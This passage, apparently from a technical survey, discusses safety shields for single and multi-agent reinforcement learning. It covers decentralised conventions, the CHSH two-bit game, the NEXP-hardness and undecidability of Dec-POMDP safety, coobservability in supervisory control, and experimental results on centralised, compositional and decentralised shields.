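The agents could also take turns, for instance by giving cell 3 to A at even time steps and to B at odd ones. This is how a traffic light works. Alpturer and colleagues consider a junction at which vehicles have a common clock but exchange no messages. Taking turns by the clock is safe, but a vehicle will sometimes wait when nobody else is there, because it doesn't have enough information to avoid this. Alpturer and colleagues prove that, without messages, no safe protocol improves on what is essentially a traffic light. One protocol improves on another if, at the first moment when the two differ, it lets through the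 same vehicles plus at least one more.

### When agents follow different conventions

Two safe conventions can be unsafe in combination. Suppose that the state is (2,4), A follows a convention that gives cell 3 to A, and B follows one that gives it to B. Both shields permit their agents to enter the cell, and the agents may collide there. A cannot detect the mismatch from its observation, since it sees only an empty cell 3 either way. If instead each agent's convention gives the cell to the other agent, both will stay out, which is safe but wasteful.

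Fagin and colleagues credit the philosopher David Lewis with observing that a convention must be common knowledge in the group that follows it. Drivers, for example, rely on everyone knowing that green means "go". Collision avoidance still needs little common knowledge about the current state. A designer who installs matching shields makes the convention common knowledge from the start, in Moses's technical sense, because the agents follow it in every possible course of events. The agents don't have to establish any other common knowledge while they act.

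The shields' guarantee then depends on every agent having the right shield. Melcer and colleagues assume that all agents follow the same protocol, and *Rules of the Road* (2020) proves its driving rules safe on the assumption that every car obeys them. *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains* also makes the general point that an agent might do better by breaking a rule that everyone else obeys. A shield prevents the agent it controls from doing this, but it does not control vehicles from other manufacturers.

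### Same action or opposite actions

In the corridor, staying was always safe, so the designer could choose an owner for each cell and still leave every agent a safe action. Melcer and colleagues give an example in which no action is always safe. Two agents each choose between actions a₀ and a₁. They must choose the same action in state s₀ and opposite actions in state s₁. Only agent 1 can tell the states apart.

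The agents are safe if agent 2 always plays a₀, while agent 1 plays a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁. Agent 2 never learns which state it is in, but it knows agent 1's rule, so it knows that the joint action will be safe, as the first theorem requires.

The roles cannot be reversed. If agent 1 always plays a₀, agent 2 must play a₀ in s₀ and a₁ in s₁, which it cannot do because the states look the same to it. Both arrangements are safe when we consider each state separately, so a designer who chooses actions for each state separately can miss a solution. Algorithms that search for conventions therefore have to consider many states together.

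If each agent observes the same thing in s₀ as in s₁, there is no solution, because each shield must permit the same actions in both states. Whichever permitted actions the agents choose, the two are either the same, which is unsafe in s₁, or different, which is unsafe in s₀. Choosing at random does not help. Each joint action is safe in one state and unsafe in the other, so if the states are equally likely, any way of choosing is safe exactly half the time.

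A team can be safe even when neither agent learns anything about the state from its own observation. Suppose that each agent sees a random bit, 0 or 1, and that the state is s₁ exactly when the bits differ. Neither agent's bit gives it any information about the state, because the other agent's bit is equally likely to match it or not. But if each agent plays a₀ when it sees 0 and a₁ when it sees 1, their actions differ exactly when the state is s₁. So whether a team can be safe depends on more than what each agent knows about the state. A small change to this example makes safe rules impossible.

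### Two bits and no safe rules

Suppose now that the agents must choose opposite actions when both bits are 1 and the same action otherwise. Any other choice leads to a bad state. The four combinations of bits are equally likely. Physicists call this task the CHSH game, after Clauser, Horne, Shimony and Holt. *Non-locality and Communication Complexity* (Buhrman, Cleve and colleagues, 2009) analyses it as a problem for two computers that cannot communicate.

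A central controller that sees both bits always has two safe joint actions. An agent that sees 0 knows that the actions must match, and only an agent that sees 1 is unsure whether they must.

Let the actions be 0 and 1. Agent 1's rule consists of two numbers: a₀, its action when it sees 0, and a₁, its action when it sees 1. Agent 2's rule is b₀ and b₁. If we add modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0, the sum of two actions is 0 when they match and 1 when they differ. The rules must then satisfy four equations:

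| Agent 1 sees | Agent 2 sees | The actions must | Equation modulo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | match | a₀ + b₀ = 0 |
| 0 | 1 | match | a₀ + b₁ = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | match | a₁ + b₀ = 0 |
| 1 | 1 | differ | a₁ + b₁ = 1 |

Adding all four equations gives 0 on the left, whatever the values are, because each of a₀, a₁, b₀ and b₁ appears there twice. It gives 1 on the right. So no pair of rules can satisfy all four equations, and every pair leads to a bad state for at least one combination of bits.

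No decentralised shield can solve the problem either. A shield that satisfied the product condition would permit each agent at least one action after each bit, and every combination of permitted actions would be safe. Picking one permitted action for each agent and each bit would then give a pair of rules that is always safe, but no such pair exists.

The best possible success rate is 3/4. If both agents always play 0, they fail only when both bits are 1, which happens a quarter of the time. No pair of fixed rules can do better, because every pair fails in at least one of the four equally likely cases. Agents that choose at random, even with coin tosses shared in advance, are picking one of these pairs by chance, so their average cannot exceed 3/4. Buhrman and colleagues show that if the agents use shared coin tosses to choose at random which of the four equations to break, they succeed with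 probability 3/4 for every combination of bits, so the result no longer depends on how likely each combination is.

If the agents share a pair of entangled particles and measure them in ways that depend on their bits, they can succeed about 85% of the time without communicating. Buhrman and colleagues prove that this is the limit for entangled particles, so the agents still can't be certain of avoiding a bad state. In a related task for three agents, fixed rules again succeed at most 3/4 of the time, but entangled particles allow the agents to succeed every time. *Learning to Coordinate via Quantum Entanglement in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Gardiner, Romero and colleagues, 2026) places such strategies in the Dec-POMDP framework and shows that agents with entangled particles can do strictly more than agents with shared coin tosses, and strictly less than agents with full communication.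 *Quantum advantage in decentralized control of POMDPs* (Anantharam, 2025) shows that the advantage from entanglement can persist when the agents act repeatedly and care about their long-run average reward, although in some cases it disappears.

Ordinary communication solves the two-bit problem much more simply. Before they act, agent 1 sends its bit to agent 2. Agent 1 then always plays 0, and agent 2 plays 1 if both bits are 1 and 0 otherwise, so their actions differ exactly when they should. This is the same solution as in the same-or-opposite example, where one agent knew the state and the other always played the same action, because the one transmitted bit tells agent 2 the rest of the state.

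## Limits on computing safe decentralised policies

Four equations showed that the two-bit problem has no safe pair of rules, but larger problems need an algorithm. In principle, an algorithm can always find the best joint policy for a fixed number of steps, but this can take impractically long. No algorithm can decide in general whether a team with unlimited memory can stay safe forever, though this becomes possible if the agents' memory has a fixed limit.

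### Planning for a fixed number of steps

Suppose each of two agents has three actions and two possible observations, and acts four times. A deterministic policy gives an agent one action for each sequence of observations it may have received. There is one such sequence before the first action (the empty one), two before the second, four before the third and eight before the fourth, for a total of 15. Each agent therefore has 3¹⁵ = 14,348,907 policies, and the team has about 2 × 10¹⁴ pairs of policies. A computer that evaluated a million pairs per second would need about six and a half years to try them all. With a fifth step, there would be 31 sequences and about 4 × 10²⁹ pairs.

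Good planners don't try every pair, but *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* proves that no planner can escape the difficulty altogether. The question it studies is whether a given Dec-POMDP has a joint policy with an expected total reward of at least K over T steps. The answer gets harder to compute as the agents see less:

- For one agent that sees the state, the question is P-complete. P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time, which means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description.
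- For one agent with partial observations, it is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. The known exact algorithms for this one take exponential time.
- For two or more agents with their own observations, it is NEXP-complete. NEXP contains the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, although finding one may take much longer.

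"Complete" means the question is among the hardest in its class. The results assume there are fewer steps than states. P and NEXP are known to be different, so no polynomial-time algorithm can solve Dec-POMDPs. In the worst case, any algorithm will probably need doubly exponential time, which grows like 2 to the power of 2ⁿ.

The proof uses a puzzle about whether square tiles of given types can fill an n-by-n grid, with a particular type in the top left corner. Rules restrict which types may be next to each other or one above the other. The puzzle is NEXP-complete because a short description can specify an enormous grid.

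In the Dec-POMDP version of the puzzle, the environment picks two positions in the grid at random. Agent 1 learns only the first position and agent 2 only the second, and each names a type of tile. The team loses a point if the agents name different types for the same position, break a rule about neighbouring tiles, or put the wrong type in the corner. If the puzzle has a solution, both agents can memorise it and never lose a point. If the agents never lose a point, their answers must form a solution, because any two positions might come up. In a grid of 1,024 by 1,024, the environment can reveal both positions in 40 steps, one binary digit at a time, but each agent's policy has to cover more than a million positions.

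A controller that saw both positions could name any two types that fit together and ignore the rest of the grid. Separate agents can't, because each must name a type that fits every position the other may have received. The two-bit problem was hard for the same reason.

The tile problem is also a safety problem, since a team that must not lose a point must never make a mistake. If every mistake leads to a bad state, the same proof shows that deciding whether two agents can avoid bad states for a fixed number of steps is NEXP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NEXP). The worst case is therefore no easier when the agents must be certain to avoid bad states than when they must earn a high average reward.

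The problem is still NEXP-hard if the agents' combined observations always reveal the state, as in the corridor. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* shows this for three agents by adding to any two-agent problem a third agent that sees everything but has only one action, so it can't help the others. Garrido-Merchán lists the problem as NEXP-hard for two agents as well.

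Garrido-Merchán also lists an easier case, in which each agent fully observes its own part of the environment, no agent affects what another observes or where it moves, and only the reward depends on all the agents. The two robots trying to meet on a grid are an example. This case is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, but nobody knows a polynomial-time method for finding one.

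### Staying safe without a time limit

A shield usually has to work for as long as the system runs. If neither the number of steps nor the agents' memory has a limit, there are infinitely many policies, and whether a safe one exists can be undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers the question correctly for every input. The classic undecidable problem is whether a given Turing machine, an idealised computer with a finite program and an unlimited tape, ever halts.

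Berwanger and Kaiser (2010) use a number game in *Information Tracking in Distributed Games* to show how this problem arises for teams. Two players each see a positive whole number, and player 2's number is either equal to player 1's or one larger. Each player announces a number, and the difference between the announcements must match the difference between the numbers they saw. If player 2 sees 1, it must announce 1.

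The only rules that always work are for both players to announce the number they saw. If player 1 sees 1, player 2 may have seen 1 too and will then announce 1, so player 1 must also announce 1. If player 2 sees 2, player 1 may have seen 1 and will then announce 1, so player 2 must announce 2. The argument continues through all the numbers. Each player is only ever unsure between two numbers, but it needs about 200 such steps to justify its announcement when it sees 100.

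The same task can arise in an environment with finitely many states if each player's number is the time step in which that player receives a signal. Undecidability follows if the players have to announce successive stages of a computation instead of numbers.

Hermanns, Krčál and Vester (2016), in *Distributed Synthesis in Continuous Time*, show that no algorithm can decide for every two-agent Dec-POMDP whether the agents have policies that reach a target with probability 1. For any Turing machine that starts with an empty tape, they build a Dec-POMDP in which such policies exist exactly if the machine never halts. An algorithm that could always decide whether such policies exist would therefore solve the halting problem.

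A configuration of the machine consists of the symbols on its tape, the position of its head, and its program state. The agents can "play" a configuration by using one action for each symbol. They go through the tape from left to right, insert the program state just before the cell under the head, and finish with the end marker #. Consider a machine that stays in program state q, writes a 1, moves right, and repeats this forever. Its first three configurations are

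q #  
1 q #  
1 1 q #

Both agents normally see white. At a random time, the environment either goes straight to the target or shows each agent black once, after which that agent has to play a configuration. There are three cases:

- Both agents see black in the first step. Both must play the machine's first configuration.
- Both agents see black in the same step, which may be a later one. Both must play the same sequence.
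- Agent 1 sees black one step before agent 2. Agent 2 must play the configuration that follows agent 1's.

The agents miss the target if they make a mistake or if they play a configuration in which the machine has halted.

An agent that sees black in step j must play the machine's jth configuration, because it knows the time but not what the other agent sees. In step 1, both agents may have seen black, so each must play the first configuration. Suppose the rule holds for step j. If agent 2 sees black in step j + 1, agent 1 may have seen it in step j and played the jth configuration, so agent 2 must play configuration j + 1. If agent 1 sees black in step j + 1, agent 2 may have seen it at the same time, so agent 1 must play that configuration too.

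The environment needs only finitely many states to check the agents. A step of a Turing machine changes the tape only near the head, so the environment can compare two successive configurations symbol by symbol while storing only a few symbols.

If the machine never halts, agents that follow the rule reach the target with probability 1. If it halts, there is a positive probability that at some step both agents see black and have to play a halted configuration. Any other choice would risk a mistake in another case, so no policies reach the target with probability 1.

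### Safety, reachability and the number of players

The agents in this construction have to reach a target, whereas a shield has to avoid bad states. Berwanger and Kaiser treat the safety version, in which a halted configuration is unsafe. Two players can then stay safe forever if and only if the machine never halts, so the safety problem is undecidable too.

This result is about sure winning, where the players must succeed whatever the environment does. For safety, this is the same as succeeding with probability 1 in a Dec-POMDP where each of the environment's possible moves has a positive probability, because any sequence of moves that leads to a bad state does so after finitely many steps, and therefore with positive probability. The result thus carries over to Dec-POMDPs with two agents. It also applies to decentralised shields with unlimited memory, because any safe joint policy gives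 a shield that permits only the actions the policy prescribes.

For reachability, winning with probability 1 differs from sure winning. In the construction by Hermanns and colleagues, the environment could show white forever, just as a fair coin could always land tails. This has probability 0, so it does not prevent the agents from reaching the target with probability 1, but it would rule out sure winning.

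Authors also count players differently. Hermanns and colleagues count the environment as a player, so they describe the safety result as one about three-player games, while Berwanger and Kaiser speak of two players against the environment. In a Dec-POMDP, chance replaces the environment, which leaves two agents. The number of players does not by itself determine whether a game can be solved. *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (2014) solves three-player games in which only one player has partial observations. In *Games with a Weak Adversary*, Chatterjee and Doyen (2014) attribute the difficulty to two teammates having incomparable information, where each may see something that the other does not.

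Results of this kind are older than Dec-POMDPs. Berwanger and Kaiser trace them to Peterson and Reif's 1979 work on games with imperfect information. In *Distributed reactive systems are hard to synthesize* (1990), Pnueli and Rosner studied distributed synthesis, the problem of finding a program for each of several processors, with given connections between them, so that together they satisfy a specification whatever inputs the environment sends. The problem is undecidable even for two processors that receive separate inputs and cannot communicate with each other.

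### What one agent can decide

A single agent with partial observations does not face this obstacle. *Qualitative Analysis of Partially-observable Markov Decision Processes* (Chatterjee, Doyen and Henzinger, 2009) shows that an algorithm can decide in exponential time whether such an agent can stay safe, or reach a target, with probability 1. For safety, the agent only has to remember its possible-state set. With ten states, as in the corridor, there are at most 1,023 such sets, however long the agent's history. A team has no equally compact summary, because an agent's correct action may depend on arbitrarily long chains of reasoning about what the others have seen.

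The number of sets grows exponentially with the number of states, and Chatterjee and colleagues prove that an agent sometimes needs that much memory. A single agent's advantage also applies only to questions about certainty. For example, it is undecidable whether the agent can reach a target with a probability of at least 0.9. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) note in *Revealing POMDPs* that it is even undecidable whether one agent can get arbitrarily close to probability 1.

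| Question | One agent that sees the state | One agent with partial observations | Two or more agents with different observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the expected reward reach K in fewer steps than there are states? | P-complete | PSPACE-complete | NEXP-complete |
| Is there a policy that surely avoids bad states forever? | polynomial time | exponential time | undecidable |
| Is there a policy that reaches a target with probability 1? | polynomial time | exponential time | undecidable |
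| Is there a policy that reaches a target with probability at least p? | polynomial time | undecidable | undecidable |

Some questions about Dec-POMDPs are therefore undecidable even with only one agent. Garrido-Merchán points out that planning over an infinite horizon is undecidable for teams because it already is for one agent. The questions about certainty, which are the ones that matter for shields, are decidable for one agent but not for a team.

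### Shields with limited memory

An algorithm can still find shields with a fixed amount of memory. For example, suppose two agents each have three actions and two possible observations, and each agent's shield reads only the current observation. Each shield must permit one of seven non-empty sets of actions after each observation, so there are 7² = 49 possible shields for each agent and 2,401 pairs. An algorithm can check each pair by following every permitted joint action from the starting states and testing the product condition in each state it reaches, until it either finds a safe pair or proves that there is none.

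If each shield can also store one bit, it must specify a set of permitted actions and a new bit value for each of the four combinations of bit and observation. This gives 7⁴ × 2⁴ = 38,416 shields for each agent and about 1.5 billion pairs. The search is still finite, and a SAT solver, a program that searches for solutions to logical constraints, can often avoid checking every pair.

If the search fails, there may still be a safe pair of shields with more memory. An algorithm could try one bit, then two, then three, and would eventually find a safe pair if one exists with finite memory. If none exists, it would run forever, and no general rule can determine when it should stop. Berwanger and Kaiser prove that it is undecidable whether a team has a winning strategy with finite memory of any size. They also describe classes of games in which such strategies exist but no computable function of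 the game's description bounds the memory they need.

Fixing the agents' memory in advance therefore guarantees that the search will end, but rules out some solutions. This is usually reasonable, since real agents have limited memory anyway.

### Coobservability

Control engineers study a similar problem in supervisory control theory, which models a system as a sequence of events. A supervisor can block some events, such as a car entering a tunnel, but not others, such as a breakdown. In decentralised supervisory control, several supervisors each observe some of the events and can block some of them. In the standard version, an event can happen only if every supervisor able to block it allows it.

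A specification says which sequences of events are legal. It is coobservable if, whenever a blockable event would make a legal sequence illegal, at least one supervisor that can block the event can tell that it must. Komenda and Masopust (2015), in *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, define this as follows. Let Pᵢ(s) be the part of sequence s that supervisor i observes. If s is legal, and a blockable event σ could follow it but would make it illegal, then some supervisor i that can block σ must satisfy

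there is no legal s′ with Pᵢ(s′) = Pᵢ(s) for which s′σ is legal

This supervisor can always block σ after observing Pᵢ(s) without ever blocking a legal event.

Suppose a tunnel has a fan and a pump. Supervisor 1 notices if the fan fails, supervisor 2 notices if the pump fails, and either can stop cars from entering. If no car may enter after either failure, the specification is coobservable, because a supervisor that notices a failure knows it has to act. If cars must stay out only when both machines have failed, the specification is not coobservable, because after both failures each supervisor knows of only one and can't tell whether entry is still legal.

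Komenda and Masopust state that supervisors can exactly enforce a specification if and only if it is coobservable and no unblockable event can make a legal sequence illegal.

An algorithm can check coobservability by searching for a counterexample. With two supervisors, a counterexample consists of a sequence s after which σ is illegal, a sequence s′ that looks like s to supervisor 1, and a sequence s″ that looks like s to supervisor 2, where σ is legal after both s′ and s″. The algorithm can build all three sequences at once by running copies of the system side by side. If the system model has 50 states and the specification model has 20, it checks at most 50 × 20 × 20 × 20 = 400,000 combinations of states. Each further supervisor that can block σ adds a factor of 20, so the running time is polynomial for a fixed number of supervisors but exponential in that number.

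If the specification fails the check, the designer needs a stricter one that passes. In the tunnel, one such rule could keep cars out whenever the fan has failed, and another could keep them out whenever the pump has failed. Each rule is coobservable, but a specification that allows everything either rule allows is not, because it keeps cars out only when both have failed. So there is no single most permissive solution, just as cell 3 of the corridor could go to either agent but not to both.

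Finding a stricter specification is easy if safety is the only requirement. Supervisors are safest when they block everything they can, so if that is not safe, no other supervisors would be. But if the system must also be nonblocking, meaning that it can always still complete its task, it is undecidable whether suitable supervisors exist, as Tripakis proved in 2004 and Thistle in 2005.

Agents in a Dec-POMDP may have no such safe default, as the same-or-opposite example showed. This is why safety alone can be undecidable for them.

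Cai, Zhang and Wonham (2016), in *Relative Coobservability in Decentralized Supervisory Control of Discrete-Event Systems*, avoid the problem by replacing coobservability with a stronger condition that requires all supervisors able to block an event to reach the same decision about it. Under this condition, there is always a most permissive solution, and their algorithm computes it. But this solution may forbid far more than necessary. In the tunnel, for example, the supervisors notice different failures, so they could agree only by never letting any car in.

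### Restrictions that restore decidability

The undecidability proofs rely on agents having incomparable information. Chatterjee and Doyen report that the problem becomes decidable if the agents form a chain in which each sees everything the next one sees. A better-informed agent then knows what a less-informed one has observed and, if it also knows that agent's policy, can predict what that agent will do. The same-or-opposite example meets this condition because only agent 1 could tell the states apart, but the two-bit problem does not, because each agent sees a bit that the other does not. Even when the agents form a chain, there may be no safe policy.

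Berwanger and Mathew (2017), in *Infinite games with finite knowledge gaps*, let information flow in any direction but require that the players keep regaining common knowledge of the state. Robots might do so if they always return to a charging station from which they can see each other and everything else that matters. After each return, they no longer need to reason about earlier observations. Asadi and colleagues find a similar effect for a single agent. If every state has a positive probability of being announced to the agent on each visit, an algorithm can approximate the best probability of success in exponential time.

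Communication can also help. *Asynchronous Games over Tree Architectures* (Genest, Gimbert and colleagues, 2012) considers processes that run at their own speeds and can tell each other everything they know whenever they meet. The problem is decidable if the network of possible meetings contains no loops, but the running time can be a tower of exponentials whose height grows with the network's depth. *(Un)Decidability Bounds of the Synthesis Problem* (2023) shows that a related safety problem is decidable for up to four players on any network. It also cites a proof that a version with six or more processes and a different goal is undecidable, so exchanging everything at meetings is not always enough to make the problem decidable.

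Agents can also communicate through timing. Hermanns and colleagues describe two agents that act in continuous time and can postpone their next joint action. One agent can reveal a secret bit by choosing an odd second for the action if the bit is 0 and an even second if it is 1. In their model, two agents that can always postpone in this way can share the whole state with probability as close to 1 as they like. An algorithm can then compute in exponential time whether they can get arbitrarily close to a given probability of success.

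The problem is simplest if all the agents make the same observations and know each other's policies, because an algorithm can then treat them as a single agent, as it can with full communication.

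## Shields for a single observer and for agents that see the same thing

Researchers built the first shields for the simple case in which all the safety-relevant information is in one place, because there is only one agent or because all the agents see the same thing. The algorithm behind these shields is still useful when agents see different things, since one way to get a decentralised shield is to compute a centralised one and split it.

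### Computing a centralised shield

A centralised shield reads the full state and permits or forbids joint actions. To compute one, a designer needs a model that lists the possible next states for every state and joint action, but not their probabilities. The algorithm works backwards from the bad states:

1. Mark every bad state as unsafe.
2. In each remaining state, forbid every joint action that can lead to an unsafe state.
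3. If a state has no permitted joint action left, mark it as unsafe too.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no more states become unsafe.

In symbols, let Post(s, a) be the set of states that joint action a can lead to from state s. W₀ contains every state that is not bad, and each round keeps only the states with a way to stay in the current set:

Wₖ₊₁ = {s in Wₖ : Post(s, a) ⊆ Wₖ for some joint action a}

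The sets can only shrink and there are finitely many states, so eventually a round leaves the set unchanged. This final set W is a fixed point. In each state s of W, the shield permits exactly the joint actions a for which Post(s, a) ⊆ W.

Suppose two trams approach a crossing on different lines. Each starts at a signal three steps away, where it can wait or go. A tram that has left its signal is too heavy to stop. It rolls one step closer at each time step, spends one step on the crossing, and is then gone. A state gives each tram's distance from the crossing (3, 2, 1 or 0) or "gone", so there are 25 states. The only bad state is (0,0), in which both trams are on the crossing.

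| Round | Newly unsafe state | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| start | (0,0) | the trams collide |
| 1 | (1,1) | both must roll to (0,0) |
| 2 | (2,2) | both must roll to (1,1) |
| 3 | none | the algorithm stops |

The shield needs to intervene only in (3,3), where it forbids the trams from going together and permits the other three joint actions. A filter that looked only one step ahead would let both trams go there, and would first reject a joint action in (1,1), where neither tram can stop.

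Now suppose that wet rails can delay a rolling tram by a step. In the first round, (1,1), (1,0) and (0,1) become unsafe, because each can lead to (0,0). The second round adds (2,2), (2,1), (1,2), (2,0) and (0,2). All nine states in which both trams are past their signals are now unsafe, so the shield lets a tram leave its signal only if the other is gone or stays at its own signal. Railways use much the same rule, which here follows from the model.

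The shield is safe because every permitted joint action leads to a state in W. No state in W is bad, and each has at least one permitted joint action. The shield is also as permissive as possible, because it forbids a joint action only if that action can lead to a state outside W, from which an accident could happen by chance whatever the agents did next.

The model can be quite rough. Alshiekh and colleagues computed a shield for their water tank from a few facts: the tank holds 100 litres, an open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, 0 to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve has to keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100.

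The main weakness of centralised shields is their size. If each agent has five actions, two agents have 25 joint actions and six have 15,625. The number of states grows in the same way.

### Restricting a choice or replacing it

A finished shield can act before or after the agent chooses an action. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) defines a pre-shield as a function from states to sets of permitted actions, from which the agent chooses. It defines a post-shield as a function that takes a state and an action and returns an action, so the agent chooses freely and the shield replaces the choice if it is unsafe.

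A post-shield works even with an agent that doesn't know about the shield or whose policy is already fixed. But if the agent is still learning, the designer must decide what it should learn when the shield replaces its action. Alshiekh and colleagues consider punishing the agent for its unsafe choice, or giving that choice the reward the replacement earned. In both cases the final policy may still choose unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. They also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

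The 2017 experiments were small. A simulated car learning to drive around a block never hit a wall when it had a shield, but without one it still hit walls at the end of training. In one grid world, a robot found the best path only when it ranked three actions and received no punishment for unsafe ones. In the Atari game *Seaquest*, the shield enforced two rules about when the submarine may surface, and the agent's scores stayed about the same.

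Both methods have drawbacks when several agents choose separately. With a pre-shield, each agent might pick its part of a different safe joint action, like the robots at the junction. A post-shield for joint actions avoids this problem, but it has to collect every agent's choice before any agent acts.

### One agent that cannot see the state

*Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (Junges, Jansen and Seshia, 2020) extends shields to a single agent with partial observations. It replaces states with sets of states the agent might be in. A set is bad if it contains a bad state. An action can lead from one set to several others, depending on what the agent observes next, and the shield permits the action only if all of these sets are safe.

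An algorithm must compute safe actions for sets of states, because an action can be safe in every state of a set if the agent knows which state it is in, but unsafe if it doesn't. Suppose that an agent is outside a room with two doors, one of which has a tiger behind it. The agent can look through a window to find out which, or go straight in. Once inside, it must open a door. Both states inside the room are safe for an agent that knows where the tiger is, so an algorithm that worked on single states would let the agent go straight in. But neither door is safe in both states, so an algorithm that works on sets marks the set {tiger on the left, tiger on the right} as unsafe and forbids the agent to enter before it has looked.

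The difficulty is again the exponential number of sets. *A Symbolic SAT-based Algorithm for Almost-sure Reachability with Small Strategies in POMDPs* (Chatterjee, Chmelík and Davies, 2015) avoids listing them all by using a SAT solver to look for policies that need little or no memory. Junges and colleagues build on this with an algorithm that finds one simple policy, records the sets from which it works, and then looks for further policies that can hand over to it. The algorithm adds safe sets as it runs, instead of starting with a larger collection and removing sets from it. A designer can therefore stop it at any time and still have a safe shield, although the shield may forbid more than necessary.

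In a test on twelve grid problems with a limit of 15 minutes each, the new algorithm finished all twelve, including one with 816 states and about 8 × 10²⁵ sets of possible states. A standard model checker that worked on the full collection of sets finished only three.

These shields prevent accidents and keep the agent out of dead ends from which it could no longer be certain of reaching its target. A shield cannot make the agent go to the target, but an agent that keeps trying every permitted action will reach it with probability 1.

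In 2022, Carr and colleagues combined these shields with five deep reinforcement learning algorithms in six grid environments. In one, the agent had to escape a faster robot. In another, it had to cross a maze of traps without knowing exactly where it was or how far each move would take it. The table shows how often agents trained with one of the algorithms, REINFORCE, broke the safety requirement. The figures are averages over the six environments, with 5,000 episodes and at most one violation per episode.

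| Shield | Violations during training | Violations after training |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| always on | 0 | 0 |
| switched off suddenly | 1,867 | 502 |
| phased out gradually | 27 | 5 |

An agent that has always had a shield has never experienced the consequences of an unsafe action, which may be why switching it off suddenly did so much harm. When the shield blocked fewer and fewer unsafe choices, the agent mostly learned to avoid them itself. Removing the shield gradually could be good enough where accidents are only a nuisance, but safety is no longer guaranteed.

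Carr and colleagues also gave some agents their possible-state set without a shield. This helped them learn faster but did not keep them safe, because the set does not show what their actions may lead to.

Shields often sped up learning too. In the maze, an agent that moved at random crashed after about 12 steps without a shield, but reached the exit after about 47 steps with one. The benefit was much smaller in the chase, where the shield raised a random agent's chance of escaping from about 1% to 8%.

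### Building a shield in parts

Even with a good search algorithm, a single shield for a large environment can take too long to compute. *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability* (Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu, 2025) divides the environment into parts, such as the four quarters of a grid, and computes a shield for each. The model of each part also includes the states just outside it, so its shield can block moves across the border into a bad state. If the agent might be in either of two parts, it may take only actions that both shields permit.

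On a ten-by-ten maze, this cut the computing time from 598 seconds to 55. The largest environment with a stated size for which the new method produced a shield has 49,235 states, about five times the 10,368 for a single shield. The paper describes the improvement in environment size as two orders of magnitude, but these results suggest a smaller one. The researchers chose the divisions by hand.

The agents again had no violations, but agents with divided shields succeeded in 75% of training runs, while agents with a single shield succeeded in 90%. After training, both kinds of agents succeeded in 95% of runs.

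The paper proves that no permitted action leads to a bad state, but an agent can still deadlock. Suppose the two states inside the room with the tiger belong to different parts. One shield permits only the left door and the other only the right door, so an agent that went in without looking has no permitted action. A single shield would have stopped it from going in, but the separate shields may not, because each is computed as if the problem ended at the states just outside its part.

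### Several agents with a shared view

ElSayed-Aly, Bharadwaj and colleagues brought shields to teams of learning agents in *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2021). They assume every agent observes the joint state. Their centralised shield is a post-shield that checks the joint action and replaces it if it is unsafe, changing as few agents' actions as possible to make it safe. For example, if one robot stays in its cell and another tries to move into it, the shield makes the second robot stay where it is and punishes only that robot.

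They also developed factored shields for larger teams. Each shield covers one region of the map and whichever agents are in it. An agent can cross a border only if both the shield it is leaving and the shield it is entering allow the move. Otherwise, it stays where it is. Each shield must therefore account for the possibility that a departing agent has to stay, and can't let another agent take its cell too early. The method also needs a safe default action, such as staying.

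In their experiments, two agents had to cross each of four grid maps. Agents that used CQ-learning, an algorithm that takes other agents into account only where conflicts arise, averaged between 0.2 and 0.9 collisions per map in the tests after training. With either kind of shield, there were no collisions. When the penalty for collisions was raised instead of using a shield, agents that learned independently still collided, and on two maps they stopped heading for their targets.

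ElSayed-Aly and colleagues could not compute a centralised shield for more than two agents on these maps. In a different environment, factored shields prevented all collisions among four agents. Without shields, the agents collided about 207 times in one task and 14,419 times in another during 20,000 training episodes. However, the shielded agents earned lower rewards in the second task.

Both methods rely on communication at every step, because a shield needs several agents' intended actions as input. *Shield Decentralization for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2022) removes this requirement by splitting a centralised shield into local shields before the agents begin to act. The agents don't need to see the whole state, but they must all be able to work out the same label from their observations. For collision avoidance, the label could be the robots'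 positions relative to each other.

The local shields must satisfy the product condition, so that any combination of permitted actions is safe. Each shield must also update its memory without knowing what the other agents did. This can be a problem if, for example, each agent controls one valve and sees only how much water flows through every valve. If an open valve sometimes lets no water through, the other agents cannot tell at those times whether it is open or closed, and a shield that limits how long valves stay open may be unable to track how long that valve has been open.

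For each combination of shield state and label, the algorithm starts with one safe joint action and tries to add further actions for each agent. It accepts a new action only if every joint action this makes possible is safe and leaves no doubt about the shield's next state. When both trams are at their signals, it might proceed as follows:

- It starts with both trams waiting.
- It considers letting tram 1 go. The only new joint action is that tram 1 goes while tram 2 waits, which is safe, so it accepts.
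- It considers letting tram 2 go. Both trams could then go at once, so it refuses.

Tram 1 now has right of way, and tram 2 must wait while tram 1 stays at its signal. If the algorithm had considered tram 2 first, the roles would be reversed. Each agent always has at least one permitted action, because the algorithm never removes the joint action it started with.

Melcer and colleagues tested the method with two agents that had 25 joint actions. In grid worlds, the centralised shield permitted 23.30 of these on average and the local shields permitted 22.07. In an environment where the agents had momentum, the figures were 21.67 and 20.81. These averages include states where the agents are far apart and hardly need a shield, so they understate the loss when the agents are close together, which is when most of the restrictions apply.

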